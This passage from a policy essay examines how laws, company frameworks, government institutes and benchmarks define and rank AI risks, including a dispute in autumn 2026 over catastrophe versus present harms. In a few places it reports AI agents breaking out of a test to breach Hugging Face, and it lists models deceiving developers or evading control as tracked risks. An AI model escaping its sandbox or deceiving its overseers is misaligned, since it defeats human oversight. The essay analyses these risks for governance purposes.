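- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's first version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), whose definition matches California's almost word for word. The amendments also removed the requirement for a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now works mainly through disclosure, so what companies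 must disclose matters more.

Some invented events show how much the definition leaves out.

| Event | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model's expert instructions help terrorists make a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes |
| An AI agent acting alone carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes |
| Criminals closely direct an AI model through an attack that does the same damage | Probably not, because people oversee the attack |
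| A chatbot's bad medical advice contributes to 60 separate deaths in a year | No, because there is no single incident |
| A hiring tool rejects a million applicants because of their race | No |

The third event is the most surprising, because Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models are mainly about criminals who use AI as a tool.

Incident-reporting rules have similar limits. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals it, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar breach would probably count only if it involved that kind of deception. State officials will therefore hear most about the dangers that legislators already named.

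California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but SB 53 doesn't require it to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, so it has a clearer opportunity to suggest adding a risk.

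These two laws are unusual, though. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

### What the companies track

California's legislators built on the companies' own work in SB 53, whose opening findings describe safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

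The three best-known frameworks differ more than their similar language suggests. This table compares OpenAI's (April 2025), Google DeepMind's (September 2025) and Anthropic's (July 2026).

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Tracked | No threshold |
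| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 | No threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that evades or undermines human control | Research only | Tracked, with an exploratory method | Tracked |

None of the three has a threshold for discrimination, job losses or environmental damage.

OpenAI's changes show how a company's rules for choosing risks can determine which ones it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five tests a risk must pass. It has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual loss of jobs would probably fail the last test. Emotional dependence on chatbots might fail the second because researchers disagree about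 how to measure it, although that disagreement has no bearing on how much harm it does.

OpenAI stopped testing its models specifically for persuasion at the same time, although some had already reached its "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so at least one of them was probably wrong about whether a threshold was useful.

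OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again because it is one of the four risks the EU's Code of Practice specifies. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no danger levels for it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. The Code has widened OpenAI's list of risks, but OpenAI does not yet study manipulation in the same depth as the others. The Preparedness Framework, which still leaves persuasion out, remains "the foundation" for how OpenAI (2026) manages the most serious risks.

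The Frontier Governance Framework also includes the single-incident limit that Blockport reported, but as an example of systemic risk rather than its complete definition.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025. The weapons thresholds in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current in December, cover only chemical and biological weapons. The policy has separate thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with legal requirements and other harms in separate documents.

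Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" for far worse events than the state laws do, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Two people can therefore agree that catastrophic risk deserves priority but mean different things by it, anywhere from 51 deaths to human extinction.

### Narrower remits for government testers

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute's concerns included weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Effects on society had been one of the original institute's main subjects. Since the renaming, its researchers have published work on political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, so the new remit did not end all research on social harms.

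In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also looks for security problems in foreign AI systems. A strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude most novel risks. For example, nobody could have demonstrated that hundreds of AI agents would cooperate to attack another company until something like it happened.

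Supporters of these changes can reply that a small team does better work on a short list of risks, and that other agencies already enforce laws against discrimination. This is a good argument if those agencies can test advanced AI models. If they can't, narrowing the team's remit leaves discrimination to agencies that have the legal power to act on it but not the technical skill to find it.

### A map of a thousand documents

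Researchers at MIT checked about 1,000 governance documents from the AGORA database for coverage of the 24 kinds of risk that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate. MIT lists which risks the most and the fewest documents cover.

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks on AI systems | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
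| Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of economic and cultural value for human work |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The experts ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and environmental harm among those most likely to cause a catastrophe even with practical safeguards, yet the documents give little coverage to either. This doesn't reflect a general lack of coverage of present harms or a general focus on catastrophe, because loss of privacy is among the most covered risks and risks from groups of AI agents are among the least covered.

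The documents are mostly American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that never became law. A language model classified them. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that a test for an earlier version compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The chosen model tended to identify risks wherever a document used governance language. It misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that MIT's *AI Governance Map* tells readers to disregard that category's high rank.

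Such mistakes distort the results most for rarely covered risks. Suppose 5% of documents cover a risk, and the model finds them all but also wrongly includes 10% of the others. It will report coverage of 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure. For a risk that 60% of documents cover, the same error rate gives 64%. If error rates are similar across risks, the least covered ones get even less attention than the map suggests.

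A document can also mention a risk without doing much about it. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores documents by how substantively they deal with each kind of risk. The highest average, for alignment and control, was 1.04, barely above the score for a mention. The post argues that governance follows what institutions can already do rather than how large a risk is. AI companies employ people who can carry out a rule about alignment, whereas a rule about job losses needs labour ministries, schools and welfare agencies to act together.

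This explanation fits privacy, which has regulators in many countries, and concentration of power, which rarely has a single agency in charge. It fits environmental harm less well, because most governments have an environment ministry.

### What six public benchmarks test

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured attention differently, by counting test questions. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and used a language model to match each one with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's matches agreed well with those of human experts.

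| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |
| Knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
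| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions test hallucination and 31.2% test reliability. Averaging by benchmark keeps the largest from dominating, and a question can count in more than one category. None of the questions tests whether AI systems collude or conflict with one another.

These figures describe only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their survey of industry practice found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Cybench, which Murray and colleagues used for their cyberattack models, isn't in the sample either. The balance can look very different inside the companies. The section on misalignment alone takes up more than 60 of the 186 pages in Anthropic's Risk Report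 of August 2026.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. Adapting 100,000 exam questions at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, while building 100 realistic tasks for AI agents at a week each would take 4,000 hours. There would be 1,000 times as many exam questions as tasks, even though the tasks took more than twice the work.

The largest benchmark in the sample, MMLU, adds another distortion. It consists of exam questions on 57 subjects and supplies 115,700 of the sample's questions, but its creators described a set of about 16,000. The rest probably come from training material distributed with it, which companies don't normally use to test their models. Most MMLU questions count towards hallucination only because a model that lacks the relevant information may give a wrong answer.

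Prandi and colleagues find that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they reach that figure by counting hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation or deception directly.

*Bench-2-CoP* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from its numbers, which is that a company can't show it has assessed loss of control by reporting its scores on these public tests. Outsiders who rely on the tests will learn almost nothing about whether a model could escape supervision, though they will learn a lot about whether it gets facts wrong.

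### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

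Participants in one study read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

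This is good evidence against a large effect of this kind. If each type of headline went to a third of the participants, comparing two groups on a yes-or-no question would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. A ten-point fall in concern about bias would have been obvious, but a one-point fall could have gone unnoticed. The experiments also tested reactions to only a few headlines, and months of alarming news might have a different effect.

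Worry can behave differently from attention, however. Sisco and colleagues, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), studied concern about climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but people who worried more about Covid-19 did not worry less about climate change.

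### Staff hours, money and legislative time

An institution's capacity is more limited than public concern. Ten evaluators who each work 1,600 hours a year have 16,000 hours between them, and if public concern doubles, that total doesn't grow until somebody provides more money. Even then, hiring takes time because suitable experts are scarce. A legislature can't solve the problem by hiring, because its members have to debate and vote on bills themselves.

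But concern about one risk can increase the whole budget, so a smaller share doesn't always mean less money. Suppose an agency spends half of its $10 million budget on present harms, and fear of catastrophe then leads the government to raise the budget to $15 million. If the share for present harms falls to 40%, the agency spends $6 million on them, which is $1 million more than before. If it falls to 30%, the agency spends $4.5 million, which is $500,000 less. The break-even share is one third. Someone who measured only shares would report displacement in both cases.

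The best evidence on legislative agendas comes from the states. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in autumn 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier models, on 29 September and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. ZwillGen (2025) describes the same pattern across the country, with some states considering bills on frontier models and others on chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Legislators can work on both kinds of risk in one session, but this doesn't show what they would have passed if nobody had proposed SB 53.

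Erich Grunewald reached a similar conclusion in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), after looking at new policies, web searches, social media followings and fundraising by organisations working on present harms. Grunewald considered none of these conclusive by itself. The study covers a period when interest in every kind of AI risk was growing quickly, and competition for money might intensify once that growth slows.

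The UK institute's new remit is the clearest example of displacement, since the government named the subjects the institute would give less attention. But ministers chose this openly, as part of a turn towards security. Their decision doesn't show that warnings about extinction had used up the public's concern for fairness. As part of the US change, the government also removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, so people worried about speculative catastrophes had reason to complain too.

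Research on different risks can also share resources. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals for governing AI. One, OpenAI's 2023 plan, concentrates on catastrophic risks. Another, from the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, concentrates on consumer harm and the power of large companies. Both depend on outsiders examining AI systems. OpenAI would invite its own testers, while the advocacy groups want independent auditors with full access to systems and data. An auditor with that access could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

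Suppose each of the office's four detailed studies takes 15 months of work, five of which go to arranging access to models and building tools that any study could use. If the office does this shared work once, the four studies take 5 + (4 × 10) = 45 months instead of 60. It can then spend ten months studying a fifth risk and have five months left. If the studies shared no work, the time for a fifth would have to come from the other four.

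Attention is partly a fixed quantity. Within one year's budget, the hours one study uses are not available to another unless both need the same work, but over several years the budget can grow. The office can find out which case applies by recording the hours it uses on each risk and any new money that concern about that risk brings in.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies published warnings about runaway AI and human extinction. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, replied that the discussion had lost sight of what AI was already doing to people and their rights.

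They want more attention for a different list of harms, but they also argue that risk isn't an objective property of an AI model, because people choose what to name and measure, and those choices affect who has to act. If people see the danger as inside the model, the experts who built it seem to be the right people to deal with it. Words such as "safeguards" and "mitigations" then direct attention to technical repairs and away from who is accountable and what injured people can claim.

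Domino and Weedon give two examples. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, after officials raised concerns that users could unlock the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon complain that most of the discussion was about the models' capabilities, although the government had given no clear standard of evidence for its decision. Their second example is the breach of Hugging Face. People had designed the test and decided how to isolate it, but news reports described a "rogue" agent. METR's investigators treated governance as outside their scope, though they described several of those human decisions in detail.

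The Hugging Face example is persuasive. A technical investigation can show how the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and allowed the tests to continue. An account that omits who made that decision and who could have overruled it leaves out one of the easiest things to change.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote one of the essays that Domino and Weedon criticise. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it. So the two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests. But Amodei's examples are mostly choices that developers make, such as how to train a model and when to hold it back, while Domino and Weedon want the people affected by AI to have more say.

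A stronger reply from people who prioritize catastrophe is that society neglects rare and irreversible harms by default. A person rejected by a biased hiring tool can complain, sue and speak to journalists, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims who can do so. If it kills everyone, nobody will be left to claim compensation.

Ordinary liability gives companies too little reason to prevent harms that exceed what they could pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society should be willing to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removes the risk. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if the courts worked perfectly.

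Courts often handle present harms imperfectly. An applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and a small loss to each of a million people may not be worth a lawsuit to any of them. Society can neglect these harms too, although they happen every day. MIT Sloan reports that participants in the expert survey expected AI's users and the general public to suffer most of the harm while having little power to prevent it, a finding that both sides can use.

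Some of the disagreement is about values and wouldn't disappear with better data. An assessor who multiplies probability by deaths may rank a small chance of extinction above any amount of discrimination, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Many defenders of human rights reject that comparison because they think a person's right not to suffer discrimination doesn't weaken when someone else faces a larger danger.

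Human rights standards still allow for priorities. Under the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. This supports acting early to prevent a catastrophe, and equally supports acting early when a faulty system is about to deny a patient treatment. Two of OpenAI's five tests require a harm to be measurable or novel, but the UN's principles give no reason to make action depend on either.

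The office could apply the same rule to its own list by recording two things for each risk: who is being harmed now with no remedy, and what would become irreversible if the office waited a year. Suppose a welfare agency's software is wrongly cutting off payments, and an AI company plans to release a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. The office might need only two weeks to get the payments restarted and refer the case to a regulator, but three months to examine the model before its release. It has time for both if it starts examining the model before finishing a full study of the welfare software.
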